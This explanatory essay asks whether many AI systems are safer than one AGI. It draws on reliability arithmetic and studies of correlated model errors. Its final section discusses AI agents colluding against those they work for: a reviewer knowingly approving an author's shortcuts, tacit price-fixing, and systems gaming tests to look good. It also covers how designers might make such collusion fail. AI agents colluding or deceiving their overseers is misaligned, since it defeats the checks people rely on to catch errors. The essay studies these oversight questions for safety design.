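# Many AI Systems or One: Whether Distributed AI Is Safer Than a Single AGI, and How AI Institutions Fail Differently from Human Ones

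## What is a distributed AI system, and what is it being compared with?

A distributed AI system is a group of AI programs that together do what a single system would otherwise do. The idea matters mainly in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any cognitive task that people can do. Most discussions assume that AGI will be a single system. *The gathering swarm*, Gharbawi's post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes the usual image as "a single, powerful entity" that rivals or surpasses people in every domain. The alternative is many systems, each limited in some way, that divide up the work, compete for it and check one another's results. Some researchers think many systems would be safer than one, and others doubt it.

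A model is a large file of numbers, produced by training, that a computer can load and use to turn inputs into outputs. A company can load the same file on as many machines as it can pay for, and each running instance is a copy. An agent is one running AI program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message. It consists of a copy of a model plus instructions, tools, a working memory (the "context") and some control software, which engineers call scaffolding. Two agents can therefore run on the same model and behave differently, because one has a bank's records in its context and the other has a physics problem.

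Agents can also start other agents. *The rise and fall of Fable* (Nouri, 2026) describes how this works in coding products, where the agent has a tool that takes a written instruction and launches a "subagent" to carry it out. The subagent starts with either the instruction alone or a copy of its parent's context.

### Many agents, many lineages, many controllers

Suppose a company trains one model and runs a million copies of it, each working as an agent for a different customer. The system looks distributed because the other copies keep running if one machine fails. But all the agents came from the same training, so they share any flaw it left in the model, and one company can retrain or switch off all of them.

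"Distributed" can thus mean many running agents, many lineages or many controllers. A lineage is a trained model, its copies, and any models trained from it or on its outputs. A controller is a person or organisation able to instruct, change or stop a system. The company in the example has a million agents, one lineage and one controller. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, counted roughly this way in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, "there's basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

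Small changes to the example move the three numbers separately:

| Arrangement | Running agents | Lineages | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a million copies of its own model | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| It rents the model to 500 firms, which direct the agents themselves | 1,000,000 | 1 | 501, with unequal powers |
| It trains a second, unrelated model and splits the work between the two | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 |
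| Five companies each train a model from scratch and run 200,000 copies | 1,000,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Five companies run 200,000 copies each, but four trained their models on the outputs of the fifth's | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 |

Companies often build AI products on models they rent from other companies. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Cursor, a coding startup, had left a swarm of agents running for a week without human intervention, and that they had built a web browser that "kind of works". Cursor set the task, but the agents ran on OpenAI's technology, so both companies had some control over them. Product names are also a poor guide to whether two systems share a model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable and Claude Mythos separately, with different safeguards and rules about who may buy them, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model.

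The distinction between the columns matters because different arguments for distribution depend on different columns. One argument is that systems can catch each other's mistakes, which requires them to make different mistakes, and that depends mostly on lineage. Another is that distribution can keep a single firm or government from holding too much power, which requires many controllers. The number of running agents doesn't determine whether either requirement is met.

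### Where the idea came from

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler objected to the habit of imagining very capable AI as a mind with goals. Drexler started from how developers produce AI systems. They do it through research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. Once enough of these tasks are automated, the resulting system can supply a new service for whatever job comes up. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". Agents are one kind of product among others in this model, and no single one has to be general. In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. Drexler also thought that services would be easier to keep safe than a unitary agent.

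*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) started by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Ngo argued that no single human was clever enough to take over the world, and that humans did so because millions of them learned from one another. Ngo expected something similar with AI, even if developers train only one AGI, because they will want to run many copies to get more work done and to let the copies share what they learn. Ngo called the result a collective AGI. Unlike Drexler's services, its members are much alike (they may start out identical), are each generally intelligent, and might each have very large-scale goals of their own.

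Ngo then compared such a collective with a single AGI able to do as much intellectual work, and the results were mixed. Members of a collective have to communicate in some standard language, which people might be able to read, whereas the parts of a single AGI may have private ways of communicating. But the members don't have to keep their messages short or legible. A collective could also redesign how it works more easily than a single system with rigidly fitted parts.

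A group of AIs looks harder to retrain than a single AGI. Developers can train a single AGI on a new objective in the same way they trained it on the old one. With a group, they must work out which member deserves credit for a joint result. Another known problem is that an agent learning a new skill may get in the others' way, which lowers the group's reward and teaches the agent to drop the skill. Ngo was torn about how a group would affect the system's goals. Members that want different things may pull against each other and make the group less single-minded, but competition among them could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between human companies has been bad for chimpanzees. Ngo concluded that the comparison depends mostly on how developers train the individual members. If the group's members and the single AGI are trained in the same way, it is "much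 less clear which type of AGI we should prefer".

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) went further and proposed that AGI might first appear without anyone having built an individual AGI. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability arises from a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They give the example of agents producing a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks Agent B, which can search, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and Agent A writes the report. Each agent lacks something the report needs. If agents could combine in this way on enough kinds of task, the network as a whole could meet the definition of AGI, possibly with people doing some narrow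 jobs inside it.

They expect this largely for economic reasons. The best model available is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough, and even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised one may still undercut them. Scaffolding also favours specialised agents, since control software written for one trade tends to make an agent worse at others. The cost of connecting agents and tools limits the network's growth. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents find and use tools and one another, lower that cost, and Tomašev and colleagues think connections could multiply quickly if it falls near zero. They also worry that nobody would notice AGI arriving this way, because tests of individual agents would miss it. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone,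 and propose rule-bound markets as the main safeguard.

Parts of the case are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from the following year, describes a model that runs engineering work for days, and a single such agent can search, read filings and run code. The more one model can do, the less need there is for a patchwork. The point about cost has held up better, because on the same page Anthropic steers customers to a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday work.

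*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives a mathematical argument for specialists. A single model that learns many unlike tasks has to use one compromise set of parameters, while a router avoids the compromise by sending each task to its own specialist. In the paper's analysis, the single model's error after N training examples shrinks like N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. With K specialists it shrinks like K × N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the hardest single task. For illustration, with 100 million examples, D = 20, d = 4 and ten specialists, the errors are about 0.40 and 0.10, leaving constants aside. Most of this gap comes from assuming that the router hardly ever errs and that the single model has to learn the entire space without exploiting any of its structure. Large models do exploit structure, so the result is better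 read as a reason why specialists could do better than as evidence that they do.

Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, however, cites experiments in which adding agents sped up work but did much less to help groups solve harder problems, with gains that shrank quickly and might level off. It mainly concerns huge numbers of copies of the same model, so this evidence counts more against Ngo's collective than against a patchwork whose members have different skills.

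### The shapes a group can take

An AI organisation requires agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal. Many agents in one place do not necessarily make a group. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* gives the example of a company where 10,000 people each have a powerful AI, but only through 10,000 separate private accounts.

The familiar form of human organization is the hierarchy, in which orders pass down through layers of managers and results pass up. AI agents can often do without the layers. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents exchange messages so fast that one coordinator can in principle deal with every worker directly, forming a hub. Companies now sell systems organized this way. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes one session that writes its own coordinating script and runs tens to hundreds of subagents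 in parallel, and with Fable 5.2 the number can pass a thousand. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents coordinated by Fable spent eight days building a prototype operating system with drivers, windows and a login screen.

In a flat network the agents are peers, with none in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the other as a tool that takes a defined request and returns a defined result, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear ranking. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes an example in which researchers gave 50 agents three hours to found a civilisation in the game. The civilisation did not thrive, and at one point four agents spent 11 minutes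 appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. Flat groups do not always do badly, though. When the same researchers set teams against each other in a different game, the GPT agents, which behaved more like a hive, beat the Claude agents, which had a single leader, by six games to one. The teams also ran on different models, so their structure may not explain the result.

In a market, agents offer skills and other agents buy them, without anyone assigning the work. Prices carry the information a manager would otherwise have to collect. A market is also the arrangement that most naturally has several controllers, since buyer and seller usually answer to different people.

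### How things stood in late 2026

The largest teams of 2026 mix these shapes, and they usually run on one model. The best-documented case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and assigned some groups the versions of the problem that call for a proof and others the versions that call for a disproof. It used Codex, another of its products, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the answer, that the equations can break down, about 88 hours after the first of them started. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), Mollick, who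 teaches management and had expected such a workforce to need careful design, called the coordination structure "remarkably thin".

The ten thousand agents here came from one model lineage and had one controller. Partway through, OpenAI finished a further-trained version of the model and moved its agents to it. No human firm can change how all its employees think in an afternoon. A team like this is far closer to Ngo's collective of similar, individually capable members than to a patchwork of specialists.

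Agents that work for different people have also begun to interact. Mollick's personal agent, a Meta product, noticed that an airline credit was about to expire and, when asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the Australian government, gives guidance on agents that work across organisations.

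### One AI or many?

Replying to Ngo, a commenter named Donald Hobson argued that the boundary between a single AI and several is often as arbitrary as the boundary between planets and icy lumps. He suggested two tests. One is whether the parts have different final goals, so that game theory describes how they deal with each other. The other is whether, if every cable between two sets of computers were cut, each side would still be working towards something. The tests can give different results. OpenAI's ten thousand agents look like one AI by the first test, because OpenAI gave them all the same task, but they are many by the second, because both halves would presumably keep working on the problem.

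Hobson also listed how closely two AIs can be related, from nearest to most distant. They can be identical bit for bit, share a network and some past memory (as a subagent does with the parent whose context it copied), share only a network, share only an ancestor in training, or differ even in design. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to count agents, lineages and controllers separately instead of asking whether a system is "really" one. Even lineages are not sharply separated, since two models that developers train separately on much the same data belong to different lineages but may still resemble each other closely.

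The alternative is a single centralised AGI, which one organisation trains, runs and controls as a unit. Ngo's condition of equal ability has to hold here too. Otherwise, ten weak systems would be safer than one strong system simply because they are weak. The single AGI will probably also consist of many agents, since any owner would have good reason to run many copies of it, so the main differences are in lineages and controllers.

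"Safer" also needs a definition. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked Ngo whether it meant a better chance of things eventually going well or a lower chance of immediate catastrophe. Ngo answered in *AGIs as collectives* that a system is safer the less it has of the properties that make AGI look dangerous, such as unbounded goals and the ability to improve itself. Dai objected that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe and that having a little less of a bad property may change nothing. A more direct measure is the probability of catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm on a very large scale. This includes permanent loss of human control over AI, even if nobody dies immediately, but not a market crash that ruins thousands of people if the economy can recover.

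## Are many AI systems less likely to fail than one?

An airliner has a second engine, and a bank asks two people to approve a large payment, because one engine or one clerk will sometimes fail. The safety argument for distributed AI is much the same. A single centralised AGI might develop a dangerous goal in training, or an attacker might tamper with it, and no other system of similar ability could detect the problem or take over.

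### The case for many systems

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, argues that relying on a single system makes accidents more damaging and gives thieves and extortionists an obvious target. The post also argues that many organisations and users would together put more effort into finding flaws than a single organisation would. The public has often found problems in newly released models that extensive internal testing had missed.

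The post's example of a better design is seL4, the small core of an operating system. A component running on seL4 can use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use, and mathematical proofs show that the components are isolated from one another. Autonomous systems secured with seL4 withstood a hacking challenge by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The design follows the principle of least authority, which gives each part only the access its job requires, so that anyone who hijacks that part gains little. For example, an agent that looks up company filings needs a search tool but not access to the company's bank account.

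The fullest version of the argument is in Drexler's 2019 report on AI services. If a system consists of separate services, developers can test each one alone, reuse those that work, replace those that don't, and run two that do the same job in case one breaks. They can also restrict the information a service receives, the computing power it uses and what it remembers between jobs. These limits work even if nobody understands what happens inside the service.

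Drexler also thought that tests of separate services would be more informative. For example, if a separate service predicts which actions people would object to, developers can check its predictions directly. If that ability is part of an agent with its own goals, the agent might score well because its predictions are good or because it has a reason to look good during tests.

AI services could also check one another. People who build complex things often collect several proposals, send them to independent reviewers and ask a "red team" to attack the result. Drexler expected AI services to fill all these roles, and thought the method would still work at superhuman levels of ability. But he cautioned that "diversity among AI systems is essential to providing independent checks".

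Drexler has since restated the idea in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in January. In his scheme, several models draft competing plans, and others look for flaws in them. People choose a plan with AI advice, specialised systems carry out pieces of it with fixed budgets and powers, and monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. Human institutions already work like this, and they have sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding the whole project. On this view, people can use a component they don't trust because no single component is critical, but only if the components don't team up.

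The 2019 report also describes ways the plan could go wrong. Good enough services could help someone build the kind of agent Drexler wanted to avoid, or help people who intend harm. Connected services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

### Narrow services and general agents

Ngo's main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't split neatly into parts. Ngo's example is writing the post itself, which required keeping in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations, essays and background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the sentences. People also use the same mental abilities for most jobs, so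 it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system.

Ngo also doubted that people would stay in charge of the services. A chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's execution of it, no longer adds anything. The company might then merge its services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Even a system made entirely of limited parts needs an overseer to combine them for each new job, and the overseer would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans. Ngo still thought a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe, so the disagreement was largely about whether services could keep up with a unified agent.

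The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that only give advice and leave the actions to people could not compete with AIs that act. If a person's approval takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the AI can at most double the system's speed, so a competitor that removes the person will win. Gwern also argued that acting makes a system smarter, because an AI that can choose which data to look at or which experiment to run next learns more from the same effort than one that has to work with what it receives.

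Events since then have partly supported both sides. AI companies train a few general models at great expense, rather than a separate model for every trade, and adapt them with instructions, tools and some extra training. They also sell agents that work for days. Ngo and Gwern were right about this. But the work is often organized much as Drexler described, with one agent giving limited tasks to many others and checking their results.

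Drexler expected components to be narrow because developers would optimise each one so hard for its task that it would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In 2026, by contrast, a subagent that checks one file usually runs on a general model that could do many other things, and only its instructions and permissions keep it to the file. Tests of how well it checks files therefore reveal less about what else it might do. Least authority becomes more important because the software around the agent has to impose limits that the agent's own abilities no longer impose. If the builder, the reviewer and the monitor all run on one model, the system also lacks the diversity that Drexler called essential.

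### How the probabilities combine

Let p be the chance that one system fails dangerously in a given period, such as a year, and let n be the number of systems. Suppose for now that the failures are independent, so that one system's failure gives no information about whether the others will fail.

If each of n systems fails independently with probability p, and harm happens only when all of them fail, the probability of harm is p^n. If a single failure is enough, it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, one system has a 10% chance of causing harm. With three systems, the chance is 0.1% if all must fail, a hundredth of the risk from one system, and 27.1% if one failure is enough, nearly three times the risk. With ten systems, the chance of at least one failure is 65%.

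Real systems can also fail for a common reason, such as a flaw in a model they share. The beta-factor model from reliability engineering assumes that a fraction b of each system's failures comes from a cause that affects all of them at once, and that the rest are independent. The shared cause occurs with probability bp, and all the systems fail independently with probability ((1 − b)p)^n, so the chance that all of them fail is about bp + ((1 − b)p)^n. With b = 0.3 and the same p and n, this is 0.03 + 0.07^3, or about 0.03.

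If three in ten failures have a shared cause, the benefit of three systems over one drops from a hundredfold to about threefold. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the term bp doesn't depend on n, so even a hundred systems would fail together with probability 0.03.

| Harm happens if | Independent failures | 30% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| The only system fails | 0.100 | 0.100 |
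| All three systems fail | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| At least two of three fail | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Any one of three fails | 0.271 | 0.220 |

Shared causes slightly reduce the risk when one failure is enough, because the failures tend to happen together. If every failure had a shared cause (b = 1), three systems would carry the same risk as one in every row. A million copies of one model come close to this for any flaw that affects all copies in the same way.

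The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows p for a catastrophic failure. The formulas also give every failure equal weight, which omits much of the reason for limiting each system's authority. If ten separate systems each run a tenth of a country's power grid, blackouts will be more frequent than with one system, but each will be smaller. That is preferable if the aim is to avoid catastrophe, because a country recovers from a regional blackout but might not recover from permanently losing control of the whole grid.

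### Which dangers need one failure and which need several

Some harms happen only if every safeguard fails. A harmful change to a bank's software gets through only if the agent that writes it, the agent that reviews it and the monitor that watches the running system all miss the problem. An attempt by one AI to seize power is similar if the other AIs are strong enough to stop it and choose to do so. Adding more systems reduces these risks, but not below the chance that a shared cause makes them all fail together.

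Some catastrophes need only one failure. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that if AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools spread widely, many people could launch attacks that threaten civilisation. If one of twenty AI systems helps someone release an engineered virus, the other nineteen can work on a vaccine, but they can't undo the release. Theft also needs only one failure, because a thief who wants a dangerous model can target the developer with the weakest security.

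Chains of agents also have this structure, on a smaller scale. In Tomašev and colleagues' example of a financial report, if one agent misreads a company's revenue, the next agent calculates the wrong trends, and the report based on them is wrong too. If each of ten agents in a chain makes an uncorrected error 1% of the time, nearly 10% of the finished reports will contain an error.

Many real arrangements combine the two structures. Suppose five companies each run a dangerous kind of AI behind three safeguards. If the safeguards fail independently, each company's risk of disaster is 0.001, and the risk of a disaster at one or more of the companies is about 0.005. If 30% of failures within each company have a cause shared by its safeguards, those risks rise to 0.03 and about 0.14. The second figure is higher than the 0.1 risk from one company running a single system with no additional safeguards.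 Adding safeguards at each company lowers the overall risk, while adding companies raises it, so the effect of having "many systems" depends on which are added.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

How much checking helps therefore depends heavily on b, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures something close to it. The paper compares the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to another 12,032. It looks at how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, since two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway. In the smaller group of models, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The real models matched 60% of the time. In the larger group, where most questions had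 nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In the most striking case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

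In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have a 0.75^20, or 0.3%, chance of getting no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Part of the gap is legitimate, since sensible firms would agree that some applicants are a poor fit. Still, applying to 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

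Accurate models are harder to compare because they agree so often by chance. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The usual correction subtracts this expected overlap from the observed overlap, then divides by one minus the expected overlap. A score of 0 means the models overlap no more than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they always succeed and fail together. If the models in the example overlapped on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5.

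Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option. They found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

They also had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. An AI reviewer will therefore tend to miss mistakes it would have made itself.

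Correlated errors reduce the effective number of systems. If n systems have errors with average correlation r, averaging their answers is about as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to assign probabilities to 568 events with known outcomes, taken from a forecasting site. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

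Other studies give similar figures. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five brought almost no benefit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by small models. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between different models, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors in repeated estimates from one model were even more correlated, at 0.91.

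Voting among models also does badly because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting on the programs' outputs gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and no group beat the best single model.

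In the legal test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. If these had been proposed actions, and any one model could block an action, only 1.6% of the mistakes would have got past all 15, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. A veto can therefore catch errors that a vote lets through. But it also raises more false alarms, because one wrong objection is enough to block a good proposal. If 15 independent reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of good proposals, together they will block 54% of them.

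How these figures change with capability matters more than any one of them. As models improve, p falls, but b rises if their mistakes also become more alike. If p halves from 0.1 to 0.05 while b doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, a single system becomes half as likely to fail, but the chance that three fail together stays at about 0.03.

All these studies count wrong answers, usually in tests without tools or long tasks. They don't measure whether models from different developers would misbehave together, for instance by hiding the same kind of error from their users. Misbehaviour could be less correlated than wrong answers if it comes from quirks of one company's training, or more correlated if it comes from methods that all the companies use.

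### Similar models or hard questions?

Models might also make the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard or have a tempting wrong answer. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the data used by Kim and colleagues, a group that also included Garg. They applied a method from exam design that gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and uses these to predict how often the model will be right. Compared with these predictions, much of the models' excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

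Their next experiment made this result harder to interpret. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and data, the models looked uncorrelated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. If every model in a sample misses a question, the method treats the question as hard, even if the models just share a blind spot. A sample of near-identical models can therefore look independent. Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline exists on which the models are independent. For the main set of models, they could not tell whether the questions were hard or the models shared blind spots.

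This is a strong objection to calling today's models a monoculture on the basis of one number. It is a much weaker defense of redundancy, because a hard question is a shared cause of failure. Suppose that three systems each fail on half of the hardest fifth of tasks and never on the rest. Each fails on 10% of tasks overall, and their failures are independent once difficulty is taken into account. Yet all three fail together on 2.5% of tasks (0.2 × 0.5^3), 25 times the 0.1% that p^n gives.

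What to do about the correlation depends on its source. If the models share a blind spot because of their training, a model with different training could help. If the task is hard for any AI, another model will add little, and people need a test that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Some errors may also come from the test itself. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* notes that errors on one of its question sets partly reflect the answer key. Models that disagree with a faulty key will all be marked wrong on the same questions.

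### Why separately trained models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how this produces joint failures. If n models learn from independent samples, the chance that all of them get a given case wrong is one model's chance raised to the power n. If they learn from the same sample, they can all miss whatever it leaves out.

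If one case in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, a shared training set of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none from that group. In that event, no model has any evidence about the group, and training more models on the same data won't help. Developers need about 4,600 cases to bring the chance of missing the group below 1%. Cohen and colleagues contrast this problem with errors from random choices during training, which a second run on the same data can often fix.

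Training methods are similar too. Spiro suggests that the three forecasting models may have converged because they share the same basic design, the transformer, and because their developers refined them with human ratings based on similar ideas of what makes an answer helpful. Spiro didn't test these explanations separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies measure their models on the same public tests, which presumably pushes them to improve in the same areas.

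Developers also copy one another more directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Drexler listed distillation as a safety tool because it lets a developer control how much information passes into a small component. Between companies, however, it can reduce safety, because the copy may pick up the original's mistakes along with its skills. The two models belong to one lineage even if rival companies sell them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that a vendor's label is weak evidence of independence.

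### Which kinds of diversity help

Easy ways of adding variety do little to prevent shared failures. In the study of programs by twelve models, rewording the instructions had a negligible effect on whether programs failed together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested two copies of a small Qwen model given the same further training from different random starting points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models in the same test.

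Choosing a checker model from another company is better on average but unreliable. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers expected Google's Gemma model to catch errors that Qwen models missed. Instead, the large Qwen model's errors were more similar to Gemma's than to the small Qwen model's. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with a more decisive one seemed to help. The second stage added 10 percentage points of accuracy where its errors differed most from the first stage's, and 3 points where they differed least. The experiment covered only six set-ups and two judge models, so these results only hint at how to choose a checker.

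Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that will fail separately. They used two measures of how much 38 models differed in their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. One compared the meanings of the answers. The other used file compression, because texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Since texts can share letters without sharing structure, the researchers subtracted the effect that remained after scrambling the order of the characters.

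They then used ten separate tests, including exams in mathematics and science, to measure how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer, compared with what the other models' answers would predict. Differences in meaning did not help predict shared failure, but differences in compressible patterns did. The score for shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 among the most different fifth.

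That is about half as much shared failure, which would be useful if it also held for dangerous failures. But some shared failure remains, and the link was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after the researchers controlled for ability and meaning. The two models in a pair may also differ in ways that don't matter for the task. A team that needs independent reviewers would do better to measure shared errors on its own work, and to repeat this whenever a developer updates a model, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends.

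This diversity does not require many controllers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single system can run several different models and combine their answers, so it can be at least as accurate as separate firms that use one model each. In its hiring simulations, firms that all used the same combination of models did best, firms with different models came a close second, and firms that all used the same single model came last. A single company could therefore have much of the protection against honest mistakes that distribution offers if it trained or bought models that really differ, but this would not protect anyone from the company itself.

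Adding models also has a limit, whichever models are chosen, because they all learned their judgement from data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that an attack which fools one learned checker may fool the others, and that poisoned data may reach all of them. Some checks avoid this problem because they don't rely on learned judgement. Drexler expects AI to write more and more software together with mathematical proofs that it is correct, and a simple program can verify those proofs. The program will reject an invalid proof even if every model finds it convincing, but it can't check whether people asked for the right thing to be proved.

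## Will separate AI agents check one another or collude?

A reviewer that runs on a different model may catch an error that the author's model would miss, but this helps only if it reports the error. It could instead collude with the author by knowingly letting the error through. Agents collude when they cooperate against the interests or rules of those they work for. Suppose one agent writes a bank's software, another reviews it, and both score better when the work is finished on time. They might settle into a habit in which the author takes shortcuts and the reviewer approves them. Neither has made a mistake, so measures of correlated error would not reveal the problem.

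### What collusion requires

Agents need four things to collude. They need a channel, which can be a chat or anything else that lets each see what the others do. Each agent must gain from cooperating and have some reason to trust the others to keep to the deal. The risk that one of them will report the rest must also be low.

Economists have studied these conditions most closely in price-fixing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers. Each earns about 0.08 a round when all four charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 when all four charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round.

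Each seller is therefore tempted to cheat unless the others can punish it. Suppose they respond to any price cut by charging the competitive price from then on, and each seller values next round's profit at a fraction d of this round's. Keeping the high price is worth 0.20 / (1 − d) in total, and cutting it is worth 0.34 + 0.08d / (1 − d). Keeping it pays if d is at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. Sellers can keep prices high this way without exchanging a message, which economists call tacit collusion.

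The threat of retaliation works only if sellers care about future profits and notice when a rival cuts its price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in a model with two sellers that collusion is harder to sustain if one seller is less patient or has worse information about prices than the other.

Agents that collude against their employer also risk one of them reporting the scheme. If n agents know about it and each independently has a chance q of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)^n. With q = 5%, two agents keep the secret 90% of the time and twenty keep it 36%.

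### Can designers make collusion fail?

Drexler argued in the 2019 report on AI services, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that designers can make collusion fail even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts. The argument rests on six conditions:

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
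| Defectors | The scheme survives them | One is enough to ruin it |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and goals | They differ, and some have opposed goals |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Messages pass only through a few fixed channels |
| Decisions | They repeat, and others can see them | Each happens once and is hard to observe |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the whole situation | Each system knows only what its task requires |

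Drexler thinks good engineering tends to produce the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. A team that wants reliable answers will collect proposals from several different systems and use others as critics, any one of which might expose a deception. The team will also limit which parts depend on which, and use fixed models that treat each question separately, so the systems have no past dealings to build trust on. An AI that considered deceiving people would then see that the attempt was likely to fail. Drexler claims only that people can build systems like this, so examples of AIs colluding don't refute the claim unless those AIs had these protections.

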